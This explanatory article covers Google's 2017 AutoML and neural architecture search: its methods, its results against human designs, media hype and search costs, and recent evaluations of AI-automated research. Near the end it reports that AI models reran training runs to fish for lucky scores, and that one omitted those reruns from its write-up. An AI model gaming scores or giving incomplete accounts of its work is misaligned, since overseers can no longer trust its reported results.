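# Google Cloud AutoML and the 2017 promise of AI that designs AI

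## What Google announced in 2017 and how the method worked

In 2017, Google gave the name AutoML to a method in which one neural network designs others. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented it on 17 May at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. The method came from Google Brain, an artificial intelligence research group within the company. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) describes a network trained there to write the specifications of other networks and to improve based on the results.

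A neural network learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers called weights. Before training, someone has to choose the network's architecture, meaning how many layers it has, how large they are and how they connect. In 2017 this was mostly work for specialists, who were scarce. Pichai hoped software could do it for non-specialists.

### The claims of 17 May 2017

In *Making AI work for everyone*, a Google blog post from the day of the keynote, Pichai wrote that AutoML had shown "it's possible for neural nets to design neural nets". He hoped that within three to five years hundreds of thousands of developers would be designing networks for their own needs, which he said "a few PhDs" could do at the time. Three to five years from the keynote would be May 2020 to May 2022.

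Pichai spoke more loosely on stage. Analytics India Magazine (2017) quoted him as wanting those developers to "use machine learning", which a person can do without designing anything. He called the candidate networks "baby neural nets" and said another network would iterate through them until it found the best one. The topic took about a minute, judging by the timestamps in AnandTech's *The Google I/O 2017 Keynote Live Blog* (2017).

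MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reported the same day that the system's designs matched the best work of human experts on an image task and beat it on a language task.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Zoph and Le had already shown, on two datasets, that a network can design a working network. Whether such designs beat those of experts depends on which human-designed networks they are compared with and how much tuning each side received. No experiment supported the forecast about developers. Nobody had yet given the method to an outside developer, and its success would depend on price and on whether developers wanted new architectures.

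The researchers promised less. In *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, a post on Google's research blog also published on 17 May, Le and Zoph (2017) described the results on both datasets as "on par with" networks designed by experts, some of them on their own team. Their paper had made a stronger claim, reporting a record on the language task. They too hoped that non-experts would one day create networks tailored to their needs, but they qualified this with "If we succeed" and didn't say when it would happen or how many people would benefit. When MIT Technology Review asked the pair whether they were putting themselves out of a job, they laughed. The technique was still too expensive for wide use, as it had tied up 800 graphics processors for weeks.

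The name AutoML caused some confusion because researchers had used it for years for a whole field, and Google applied it to its own version of one branch. The AutoML Workshop's *Call for Contributions* (2014), for a meeting at a machine-learning conference in Beijing, defined AutoML as the research area that aims at "progressive automation of machine learning". Its topics included choosing an algorithm, repairing missing values, building test sets and writing up the results. Designing architectures, which researchers call neural architecture search (NAS), is a small part of that. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, classed NAS as a subfield of AutoML (Hutter had been one of the workshop's organisers).

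Google also used the term more broadly. In a review of its Brain team's work in 2017, Google (2018) described the goal as letting computers solve new machine-learning problems without a human expert intervening each time. In the same month that it published the review, the company began selling a cloud service under the AutoML name. Li, in *Google’s Cloud AutoML service handles all the heavy work*, presented this service as the perfected form of what Pichai had shown on stage.

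### Why architectures took expert trial and error

The image networks in Zoph and Le's experiments consist mostly of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. The designer has to choose the number of filters, their height and width, and the stride, which is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. The designer also has to choose how the layers connect. A layer normally takes its input from the one before it, but a skip connection can also bring in the output of a much earlier layer.

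Le and Zoph estimated that a typical ten-layer network has about 10^10 candidate designs, equivalent to ten options per layer. No formula predicts how well a given design will perform, so the only sure way to find out is to train it, which is slow. In *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014) needed a full day on one graphics processor to train the larger of their two language networks once. An expert could therefore try only a tiny share of the possible designs and had to guess which ones to train. "We do it by intuition," Le told MIT Technology Review. In *What is neural architecture search?*, Li and Talwalkar (2018) called the usual practice "painstaking, ad hoc". The research post gave the example of GoogleNet, an image network that had taken Google's engineers years of experiment and refinement.

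People had tried to automate this before. Elsken and colleagues trace the idea back to 1989, when Miller and co-workers proposed architectures using genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine candidates and keep the fittest. From 2013 other groups had success with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for deciding which setting to try next, and by 2016 automatically tuned networks had beaten human experts on competition datasets. Given that history, Zoph and Le's description of designing good models from scratch as "an achievement considered not possible with other methods" seems a little overstated. Baker, Gupta and colleagues (2016) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took a similar approach in *Designing Neural Network Architectures using Reinforcement Learning*, training an agent to pick the layers of an image network one after another. Still, Elsken and colleagues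 say NAS became a mainstream topic with Zoph and Le's results, and White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, counted more than 1,000 papers on it since 2020.

### The two test datasets

Zoph and Le needed tasks on which many human designers had already competed. For images, they chose CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a set of 60,000 colour pictures, each only 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A network trains on 50,000 of them and is tested on the other 10,000. The usual score is the error rate, the percentage of test pictures it misclassifies.

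For language, Zoph and Le used the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text. The network reads the words in order and predicts the next one. According to Zaremba and colleagues, the standard version has 929,000 words for training, 73,000 for validation and 82,000 for testing, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It is a small and rather artificial sample of English. Zoph and Le later tried their language design on a second version, in which the network predicts single characters. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) notes that this version is all in lower case and has almost no punctuation left.

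The score for next-word prediction is perplexity. If the network gave the word that actually came next a probability $p_i$ at each of $N$ positions, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right).$$

Lower scores are better. A network that assigned equal probability to all 10,000 words would score 10,000. A score of 80 means that a network's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 80 equally likely words.

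### How the controller learned

Zoph and Le observed that a string of symbols can describe a neural network's architecture, so a network that produces strings can produce architectures. They called this network the controller and each network built to its specification a child network.

The controller is a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward. It specifies an image network layer by layer, outputting each layer's filter height, filter width, strides and number of filters in that order. At each step it assigns a probability to every option on a fixed list and draws one at random according to those probabilities. That option becomes the input for the next step, so a choice in layer five can depend on the choices in layers one to four. For skip connections, the controller computes the probability that each earlier layer should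 feed the current one, then draws a yes or no for each.

Once the string is complete, the program builds the child, trains it on the task and measures its accuracy on a validation set of pictures that the child has not trained on. That accuracy determines the reward. The search does not use the test pictures, because otherwise it could pick a network that merely happened to suit them. Zoph and Le computed the test score only once, for the design that had done best in validation.

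The reward then has to change the controller, and here ordinary training fails. Networks normally learn by calculus: one works out how the score would change if each weight moved slightly. But the child's accuracy is not a smooth function of the controller's weights, since a filter is either three pixels high or five. Zoph and Le therefore used reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for what the system has tried. Their rule, called REINFORCE, dates from a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. It estimates the direction in which to move the controller's weights, $\theta$, as

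$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(R_k-b\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P_{\theta}\left(a_t \mid a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of children in a batch, $T$ is the number of choices that specify one child, $a_t$ is the choice at step $t$, and $R_k$ is the reward that child $k$ earned. The gradient term points in the direction that would make the choice $a_t$ more probable, given the choices before it. The bracketed term determines how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one.

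The baseline $b$ is a running average of the scores of earlier children, with more weight on the recent ones. Accuracies are never negative, so without a baseline the rule would raise the probability of every choice the controller drew, and learning would depend on small differences between large increases. Subtracting $b$ makes a child's choices more likely if it scored above the recent average and less likely if it scored below. As long as $b$ does not depend on the choice in question, the estimate stays correct on average and becomes much less noisy.

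### One update by hand

Suppose the controller has to choose a filter height from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and each option initially has a probability of 0.25. These probabilities come from four raw scores called logits. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all four.

The controller draws height 5. After training, the child classifies 93% of the validation pictures correctly. On CIFAR-10, Zoph and Le cubed the accuracy to get the reward, so $R = 0.93^3 = 0.804$. Suppose the running average is 0.729, the reward for a steady accuracy of 90%. The child's reward is 0.0754 above that average.

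For a softmax, the gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ for the logit of the chosen option and $-p$ for each of the others. With $p = 0.25$ throughout:

- The logit for height 5 gets $0.75 \times 0.0754 \approx +0.057$.
- The logits for heights 1, 3 and 7 each get $-0.25 \times 0.0754 \approx -0.019$.

If the logits moved by these amounts, the probability of height 5 would rise from 0.25 to about 0.264. The real steps were different because training adjusts the controller's weights rather than the logits themselves, and Zoph and Le used a learning rate of only 0.0006. If the child network had reached only 85% accuracy, its reward would have been 0.614, which is below the average, and the signal to the logit for height 5 would have been about −0.086.

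Cubing the accuracy widens the gaps between good networks. Accuracies of 90% and 93% differ by 0.03, but their cubes differ by 0.075. This matters because good networks on CIFAR-10 differ by a few percentage points at most.

The arithmetic also shows a weakness of the method. Every choice in the string receives the same bracketed value, so if the child did well because of its skip connections, filter height 5 still gets equal credit. Only repetition can correct this, because over many children a useful choice turns up in more good networks than bad ones. This is a large part of why the search needed thousands of children.

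### The experiments of 2016

Zoph and Le ran the search separately for the two datasets.

| | Image networks (CIFAR-10) | Recurrent cells (Penn Treebank) |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | Filter height and width: 1, 3, 5 or 7. Filters per layer: 24, 36, 48 or 64. Strides of 1, 2 or 3 in some runs | Combine two inputs by adding or multiplying. Then apply identity, tanh, sigmoid or ReLU |
| Children trained | 12,800 | About 15,000 |
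| Training per child | 50 passes through the data | 35 passes through the data |
| Reward | Validation accuracy, cubed | A constant, usually 80, divided by the square of validation perplexity |

The researchers split the 50,000 training images into 45,000 for training the child networks and 5,000 for validation. They scored each child network by its best validation accuracy over its last five passes through the training data. A hundred copies of the controller each trained eight child networks at a time. With 12,800 child networks in total, the feedback came in about 1,600 batches of eight, which is very little for a search space this large. Each layer had four possible heights, four widths and four filter counts, which make 64 versions, so a 15-layer network has about 10^27 variants, not counting skip connections.

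On the Penn Treebank, the controller designed a smaller component called a recurrent cell, the arithmetic that a language network repeats at every word. The cell computes the network's new state, $h_t$, from the current word, $x_t$, and the state after the previous word, $h_{t-1}$. The standard human design was the long short-term memory cell, or LSTM, published in 1997. It has a separate memory, $c_t$, which it can keep, overwrite or read out at each step.

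Zoph and Le described a cell as a tree. Each node merges two inputs with a combining operation and passes the result through an activation function, a simple curve such as tanh. The controller labels the nodes one by one and then decides where the old memory enters and where the new memory comes out. Their miniature example has two leaves, and the controller's labels for it produce this sequence:

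1. The first leaf adds and applies tanh: $a_0 = \tanh(W_1x_t + W_2h_{t-1})$.
2. The second leaf multiplies and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: $a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}((W_3x_t)\odot(W_4h_{t-1}))$.
3. The old memory joins the first leaf: $a_0' = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_0 + c_{t-1})$.
4. The top node multiplies and applies a sigmoid, which gives the new state: $h_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}(a_0'\odot a_1)$.
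5. The new memory is the second leaf's value before its activation: $c_t = (W_3x_t)\odot(W_4h_{t-1})$.

The $W$s are weights that the child learns in training, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The real search used eight leaves, which allows about 6 × 10^16 different cells. The controller tried 15,000 of them, or roughly one in every four trillion.

### What people still decided

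People chose the operations the system could use, which limits the sense in which it "designed" anything. Le and Zoph singled out a multiplication in the winning cell, a way of combining signals that was uncommon in recurrent networks, and Le told MIT Technology Review that the system had "found something we didn't know about". The placement was new to them, but multiplication was one of the two ways of combining inputs that they had given the system. Elsken and colleagues note that prior knowledge makes the search easier by shrinking the search space, but also introduces a human bias that may keep the search from finding building blocks beyond what people already know. Zoph and Le did test a wider set of operations, adding a maximum function and a sine. The results were about as good, and the best cell did not use the sine.

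The researchers also wrote rules to keep odd network designs from crashing. For instance, they fed the original image to any layer with no input, and padded smaller layers with zeros when combining layers of different sizes. They set the image networks to start with six layers and gain two more after every 1,600 child networks. In the runs that produced their deepest network, they allowed pooling layers, which shrink the image, at only two positions.

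The training recipe also came from human designers. The researchers trained the child networks for images with the settings that Gao Huang and colleagues had used for DenseNet, a hand-designed network and one of the strongest competitors on CIFAR-10. They also followed earlier work in preparing the data, using random crops and mirror images to get more varied examples from the 45,000 pictures. In the language experiments, the controller chose only the cell.

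After each search, Zoph and Le tuned the best design by running a grid search, which tries combinations of settings from a fixed list, over the learning rate and several other hyperparameters. They trained the best language cell in three configurations and sizes. They also added 40 filters to every layer of the image network that gave them their best score. That search had allowed only 6, 12, 24 or 36 filters per layer, so the controller could not have chosen the width of any layer in the finished network.

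## Did the machine-designed networks beat human designs?

The machine-designed networks sometimes beat human designs, but usually by less than the headlines implied. In 2016 and 2017 Google's researchers tested their networks on CIFAR-10, the Penn Treebank and, with a later system called NASNet, the much larger image collection ImageNet. The machine-designed networks compared best with human designs when computing power was limited, and worst when someone later tuned the human designs just as carefully.

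### CIFAR-10

Zoph and Le's best image network had an error rate of 3.65%. They compared it with a slightly slower human-designed DenseNet, which had an error rate of 3.74%. The gap is nine of the 10,000 test pictures. Luck in the choice of test pictures shifts an error count of this size by about 19 either way, so this was a tie.

The same table includes another DenseNet, DenseNet-BC, with an error rate of 3.46%, or 19 fewer mistakes than the found network. Zoph and Le wrote that this was "not an exact comparison" because DenseNet-BC uses 1×1 convolutions to reduce its number of weights and their network did not. A 1×1 convolution processes one pixel at a time, so it can compress the data before a larger filter with little computation. The difference is real, but it is an odd reason to set the result aside, because compressing the data this way is an architectural idea, and the comparison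 was meant to test architectural ideas. The found network was also larger, with 37.4 million weights against DenseNet-BC's 25.6 million.

Before the researchers added 40 filters to every layer, the network designed by the controller had 7.1 million weights and an error rate of 4.47%. A DenseNet of nearly the same size, with 7.0 million weights, had a lower error rate of 4.10%.

The search did find a useful pattern of skip connections, though. One run, without strides or pooling, produced the shallowest of the strong networks in the table, with 15 layers and an error rate of 5.50%. The error rose to 7.97% when Zoph and Le removed all the skip connections, and to 5.56% when they connected every layer to every other.

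*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reported that NASNet reduced the error to 2.40%. The best human design in the paper's table, Shake-Shake, had an error of 2.56%. Both networks were trained with cutout, which blanks out a patch of each picture. Without cutout, Shake-Shake did better, with an error of 2.86% compared with 2.97% for NASNet.

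### The Penn Treebank and the 2017 re-test

The machine-designed language cell appeared to win more clearly, but a little under half of its lead came from size. Its best version had 54 million weights and a perplexity of 62.4, where lower is better. The best earlier model in Zoph and Le's table, a recurrent highway network, had 24 million weights and scored 66.0. With 25 million weights, the machine-designed cell scored 64.0.

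The cell also worked on tasks it had not been selected for. Zoph and Le trained the cell and an LSTM of the same size to predict characters. The cell scored 1.228 bits per character and the LSTM 1.243 (lower is better). They also put the cell into Google's English-to-German translation system, which engineers had tuned for LSTMs. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose by 0.5, which Zoph and Le said was not a huge gain.

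The comparison was uneven because most of the scores for human designs came from other groups' papers, and each group had tuned its own network with its own budget and techniques. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, all at Google's sister company DeepMind, repeated the comparison under equal conditions in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017).

They gave each type of cell the same total number of weights and tuned the training settings with Google Vizier, an automatic tuner that uses the scores of earlier trials to choose which settings to try next. Over thousands of trials, Vizier adjusted the learning rate, the weight decay, several kinds of dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't memorise the data) and the share of weights that went to the vocabulary.

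| Dataset | Weights | Layers in each | LSTM | Found cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (perplexity) | 10 million | 1 | 59.6 | 62.7 |
| Penn Treebank (perplexity) | 24 million | 1 | 59.5 | 59.7 |
| Wikitext-2 (perplexity) | 10 million | 1 | 69.1 | 75.9 |
| Wikitext-2 (perplexity) | 24 million | 1 | 65.9 | 69.8 |
| Enwik8 (bits per character) | 27 million | 4 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Enwik8 (bits per character) | 46 million | 4 | 1.30 | 1.33 |

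With 24 million weights, the best LSTM scored 58.3 on the Penn Treebank and the found cell scored 59.7. But that LSTM had four layers, and Melis and colleagues tested the found cell on this dataset with only one. With one layer each, the LSTM scored 59.5 and the found cell 59.7. Retraining the same model from different random starts moved its score by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues treated a gap of 1.0 as robust. So at the larger size, the found cell tied with the LSTM, a design from 1997, on the dataset that had guided the search.

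The machine-designed cell did worse on other datasets. On Wikitext-2, which is about twice the size of the Penn Treebank and has a larger vocabulary, the LSTM led by about four points at the larger model size and seven at the smaller. Melis and colleagues suspected that the search had fitted the cell to the Penn Treebank, but said they would need results for deeper versions to be sure. They trained only briefly on Enwik8, and they could not rule out that their set-up somehow favoured LSTMs.

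The improvement had come from training. In 2014 a large LSTM had scored 78.4 on the Penn Treebank. In the re-test, the standard trick of using the same table of word weights for input and output was worth about six points, while the found cell had set its record by 3.6. Melis and colleagues concluded that the cells had very similar capacities and that most of the apparent differences came from how well people had trained them. The search had still produced a cell that matched the LSTM on one dataset, so it wasn't a failure, but the cell was not the improvement it had appeared to be in 2016.

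### NASNet's cell

In a November 2017 blog post, *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection*, Google's Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues called their earlier results "on par" with expert designs and "constrained to small academic datasets". ImageNet was a harder test because it has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes and human designers had competed on it for years.

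Training thousands of child networks on ImageNet would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used CIFAR-10 to search for a small part, called a cell, that they could repeat to build a large network. Every copy of a cell has the same layout but learns its own weights.

The controller designed two cells. The normal cell keeps the height and width of its input, and the reduction cell halves both. Each cell takes in the outputs of the two cells before it and contains five blocks. For each block the controller makes five choices:

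1. It picks an input, either one of the cell's two inputs or the output of an earlier block.
2. It picks another input from the same options.
3. It picks an operation to apply to the input from step 1.
4. It picks an operation to apply to the input from step 2.
5. It picks a way to combine the two results, by adding them or by placing them side by side.

Any block output that no later block uses becomes part of the cell's output. Two cells of five blocks require 50 choices in all. For steps 3 and 4, the researchers provided 13 operations, including several sizes of convolution and pooling, chosen because they were common in published networks. That still allows about 2 × 10^18 descriptions of a single cell, although many of them describe equivalent cells.

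People decided where the reduction cells went, how many normal cells to stack between them and how many filters to start with. Because the same cell design can be used at different network depths and picture sizes, the researchers could take the cells found using 32-pixel pictures and stack them into a network for 331-pixel ones. They transferred only the design and trained all the weights again on ImageNet.

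### NASNet's results on ImageNet

The usual ImageNet score is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of pictures for which the network's highest-scoring label is correct. The figures below come from *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*. Operations are counted for a single picture, and each operation is one multiplication and one addition.

| Network | Designed by | Top-1 accuracy | Operations |
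|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A, largest | Search | 82.7% | 23.8 billion |
| SENet | People | 82.7% | 42.3 billion |
| DPN-131 | People | 81.5% | 32.0 billion |
| NASNet-A, medium | Search | 80.8% | 4.93 billion |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | People | 80.1% | 13.2 billion |
| NASNet-A, mobile | Search | 74.0% | 564 million |
| ShuffleNet | People | 70.9% | 524 million |
| MobileNet | People | 70.6% | 569 million |

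The largest NASNet was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than DPN-131, the best human design then published. The gap was hundreds of images on ImageNet's test, far too many to be due to chance. In Zoph and colleagues' own table, SENet, then available only as a preprint, had the same accuracy as NASNet. They acknowledged this tie when they discussed the results, but wrote in their conclusion that their networks' accuracy "exceeds all human-designed models" in every case.

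The savings in computing are more impressive. NASNet matched SENet with 44% fewer operations, and the medium version beat Inception-ResNet v2 with little more than a third of the operations. The mobile version was 3.1 points more accurate than the best human-designed one, with roughly as many operations. Cells from two other searches also beat both human-designed mobile networks, with accuracies of 72.8% and 72.5%, so the result was probably not luck.

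NASNet's features also helped with object detection, where a system locates things in a picture as well as naming them. On COCO, the standard object detection dataset, a detector built on NASNet scored 43.1%, compared with a previous best of 39.1%.

Part of NASNet's lead came from how it was trained. The researchers invented ScheduledDropPath, which switches off random paths through a cell and does so more often as training goes on. They reported that it improved NASNet significantly and that the older version, with a fixed rate, did not work well. The scores for the human designs came from their designers' own training recipes, so nobody can say how much of the 1.2-point lead came from the cell.

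### What the newspapers made of it

The *New York Times* was fairly careful in its claims. On 5 November, Metz (2017) wrote in *Building A.I. that can build A.I.* that Google "may soon" find a way to "partly take the humans out" of building AI systems. He linked this to a shortage of experts, citing estimates that only 10,000 people in the world had the necessary skills.

A month later, news reports dropped the qualifications. ScienceAlert reported that AutoML had created a "child" that "outperformed all of its human-made counterparts", and Slashdot repeated the story under the headline *Google's AI Built an AI that Outperforms Any Made By Humans*. That headline is wrong about accuracy on ImageNet, where NASNet did not outperform the human-designed SENet. ScienceAlert also said NASNet's task was recognising objects in real-time video, but the published tests used still pictures. Feldman (2017),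 in *Googles Automated AI Tool Surpasses Human Experts*, wrote that AutoML had beaten human programmers on two "industrial-strength neural networks", presumably meaning the datasets ImageNet and COCO.

None of these phrases conveys how much people had contributed. They had chosen the 13 operations, arranged the cells and invented the training technique.

### EfficientNet, ResNets and the Transformer

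Machine-designed networks stayed competitive at image recognition for a few more years. Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le published *EfficientNet* in 2019. An automated search produced its small base network, and a formula written by the researchers then increased the network's depth, width and input image size together. The largest version reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet and was 8.4 times smaller than the best previous network.

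In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Irwan Bello and colleagues ran a re-test much like the one for language. They took the ResNet, a human design from 2015, and trained it with up-to-date methods. The new training alone raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small changes to the architecture brought it to 83.4%. Their family of enlarged ResNets matched the EfficientNets in accuracy and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on Google's own chips, despite needing more operations. This also makes NASNet's savings somewhat less impressive, because fewer operations don't always mean less time.

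In language, human designs clearly beat machine-designed ones. In June 2017, a month after Pichai's keynote, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, published the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. For each word, the Transformer takes information directly from the other words through a calculation called attention, and it has no recurrent cell. Zoph and Le's controller could not have found this design, because every design in its search space was a recurrent cell.

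Google's researchers then applied search to the Transformer. David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le started from the human design, mutated it and kept the best variants. In 2019 they reported that the result, the Evolved Transformer, translated better than the original, especially at small sizes. Sharan Narang and colleagues (2021) tested it and many other proposed changes to the Transformer in one codebase. Most made no meaningful difference, and the Evolved Transformer was not among the few that helped.

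### From menus to code

Since 2025, much of the effort to automate AI design has shifted to language models that write code. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, Gemini models propose changes to a program. The system runs each new version, scores it automatically and builds on the best ones. Among other results, it sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the training time by about 1%.

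The loop of proposing and scoring is close to Zoph and Le's, but the proposals are very different. Their controller started untrained and chose from a list, so people had in effect already specified every network it could propose. A language model can write an operation that nobody listed, or leave the architecture alone and change the data or the training method. It has also been trained on many papers about neural networks, which reduces the number of trials needed but makes it hard to tell whether a proposal is new or recalled from its training data. Because it can write code freely, it also has more ways to get a good score without making a real improvement.

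CIFAR-10 is still used, now in a contest to train a network as fast as possible. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, only Fable, a model from Anthropic, added new ideas to the leading solution. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 started from an older record and gained mostly by shortening the training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight research problems, such as curating training data and pre-training language models. Each model or expert decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent carried them out, with up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The standard for each problem was the best expert attempt. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model's run cost $282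 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The models' computing efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months.

These problems suit automation because each has a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on four of them, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The experts were also better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest of them measured early on how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

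Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the submissions by novelty. None counted as "Invented", which required at least one structural component that did not exist in the literature. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined known parts. But no expert invented anything either. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for an invention.

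*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of invention, run by the research group Epoch AI. The group asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The target was to match the gain from a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain on a generous reading, and 15% once Epoch AI allowed for how much the method slowed training. Sol seems to have copied existing methods. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

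Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted its own reruns entirely. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training and still fell short of its result, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too, at least for this method.

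Models can do useful work of this kind when they don't have to invent the method. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reported that Sol worked from a fairly vague prompt. Models have done worse at open-ended research. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises a study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

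The newest comparison, *IdeaTaste* (2026), measures how closely more than 90,000 research proposals by language-model agents in four areas of computing match the papers that human researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched those papers much less closely than the papers matched one another. The agents were better at finding the directions a field would take than at turning them into concrete methods. Agreement with human papers is a debatable measure of invention, since a good idea that no human group pursued would count as a miss.

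## What the search cost and what the computing bought

The search behind Pichai's announcement took about 22,400 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day. By mid-2018 other methods could search for image networks in four GPU-days or fewer. These methods are worse at telling good designs from bad ones, though, and several studies found that randomly drawn designs did nearly as well as the ones the methods chose.

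### The bill

Zoph and Le ran 800 GPUs at once. They didn't give the duration, but *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* puts it at 28 days, which makes 22,400 GPU-days or 537,600 GPU-hours. The NASNet search used 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. A footnote in the same paper gives both totals in "GPU-hours", a slip that makes them look 24 times smaller than they were. (The appendix mentions 450 GPUs instead of 500, which would bring NASNet's total down to 1,800 GPU-days.)

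Google's researchers also tried evolution in place of a controller. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) kept a population of 100 trained networks built from NASNet-style cells. At each step their program drew 25 of them at random, copied the most accurate one with a small random change, trained the copy and discarded the oldest network in the population. One run trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days, and the winning design was AmoebaNet.

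In 2018 a cloud GPU cost around 50 cents an hour. At that price the three searches would have cost:

| Search | GPUs and time | GPU-days | Cost at $0.50 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, images | 800 for 28 days | 22,400 | $268,800 |
| NASNet | 500 for 4 days | 2,000 | $24,000 |
| AmoebaNet | 450 for about 7 days | 3,150 | $37,800 |

These prices are only illustrative, because Google owned its hardware and NASNet's GPUs were newer and faster than those used in the other two searches.

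Most of the drop in GPU-hours between the first two rows came from using less computing on each child network. The first search used about 42 GPU-hours per child. The NASNet search used about 2.4, because it trained smaller networks on faster chips, for 20 passes through the data instead of 50.

In March 2018 Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, suggested in a keynote that a hundred times as much computing might one day replace machine-learning expertise. His only example was architecture search. Google sells computing, so it had a financial interest in his being right. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to check what the extra computing achieved. A month earlier, however, Dean had co-written a paper on cutting the computing needed for the search by a factor of a thousand.

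### How ENAS and DARTS cut the cost

The early searches trained thousands of networks from scratch, scored each one once and discarded its weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018), which Dean co-wrote, describes ENAS, a method that keeps the weights. ENAS starts with one large network that contains every design in the search space, and a controller picks a design by choosing which parts to switch on. All the designs share one set of weights. The program alternates between training the weights of the chosen parts and training the controller on the validation scores. Because each new design starts with partly trained weights, the program can score it immediately. ENAS found a network with an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.65% for a NASNet of modest size.

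*DARTS* (2018) did away with the controller as well. Instead of making an all-or-nothing choice between operations, which had forced Zoph and Le to use reinforcement learning, DARTS applies all the candidate operations at once and blends their outputs:

$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o}\frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'}e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\,o(x).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $o(x)$ is the output of operation $o$, and $\alpha_o$ is a number that controls how much that operation contributes. The fraction is the same softmax that turned the controller's logits into probabilities. A small change in any $\alpha_o$ now produces a small change in the network's error, so gradient descent can adjust the $\alpha$s directly. The program alternates between improving the network's weights on the training data and improving the $\alpha$s on the validation data. At the end, it keeps only the operation with the largest $\alpha$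 in each position. The search on CIFAR-10 took four GPU-days, or $48 at the same illustrative price.

### What the shortcuts give up

A search only needs to rank designs correctly. Full training does this fairly well because each design has its own weights. Under weight sharing, thousands of designs use one set of weights, and a filter trained to follow a pooling layer may do badly after a convolution. A design's score then depends partly on how well the shared weights happen to suit it.

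In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) tested how well shared weights rank designs. They shrank the search space for recurrent cells to 32 designs and trained each one separately ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours, to get the true ranking. Then they ranked the same designs with shared weights and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average was −0.004, so on average the shared weights gave no information about which cell was better.

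For image cells they used NASBench-101, a public table of 423,624 small designs with their accuracies. Tau was 0.195, so shared weights put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) also found some correlation with the true ranking, but the top design under shared weights was actually about 15th to 19th best.

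DARTS has this problem too, and it adds two approximations. In principle, it should train the weights fully before judging each setting of the $\alpha$s, but it takes only a single gradient step, as *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) explains. At the end, it also keeps only the operation with the largest share. If three operations have shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, it keeps the first, although the other two made up 60% of the blend and nobody has tested the first alone.

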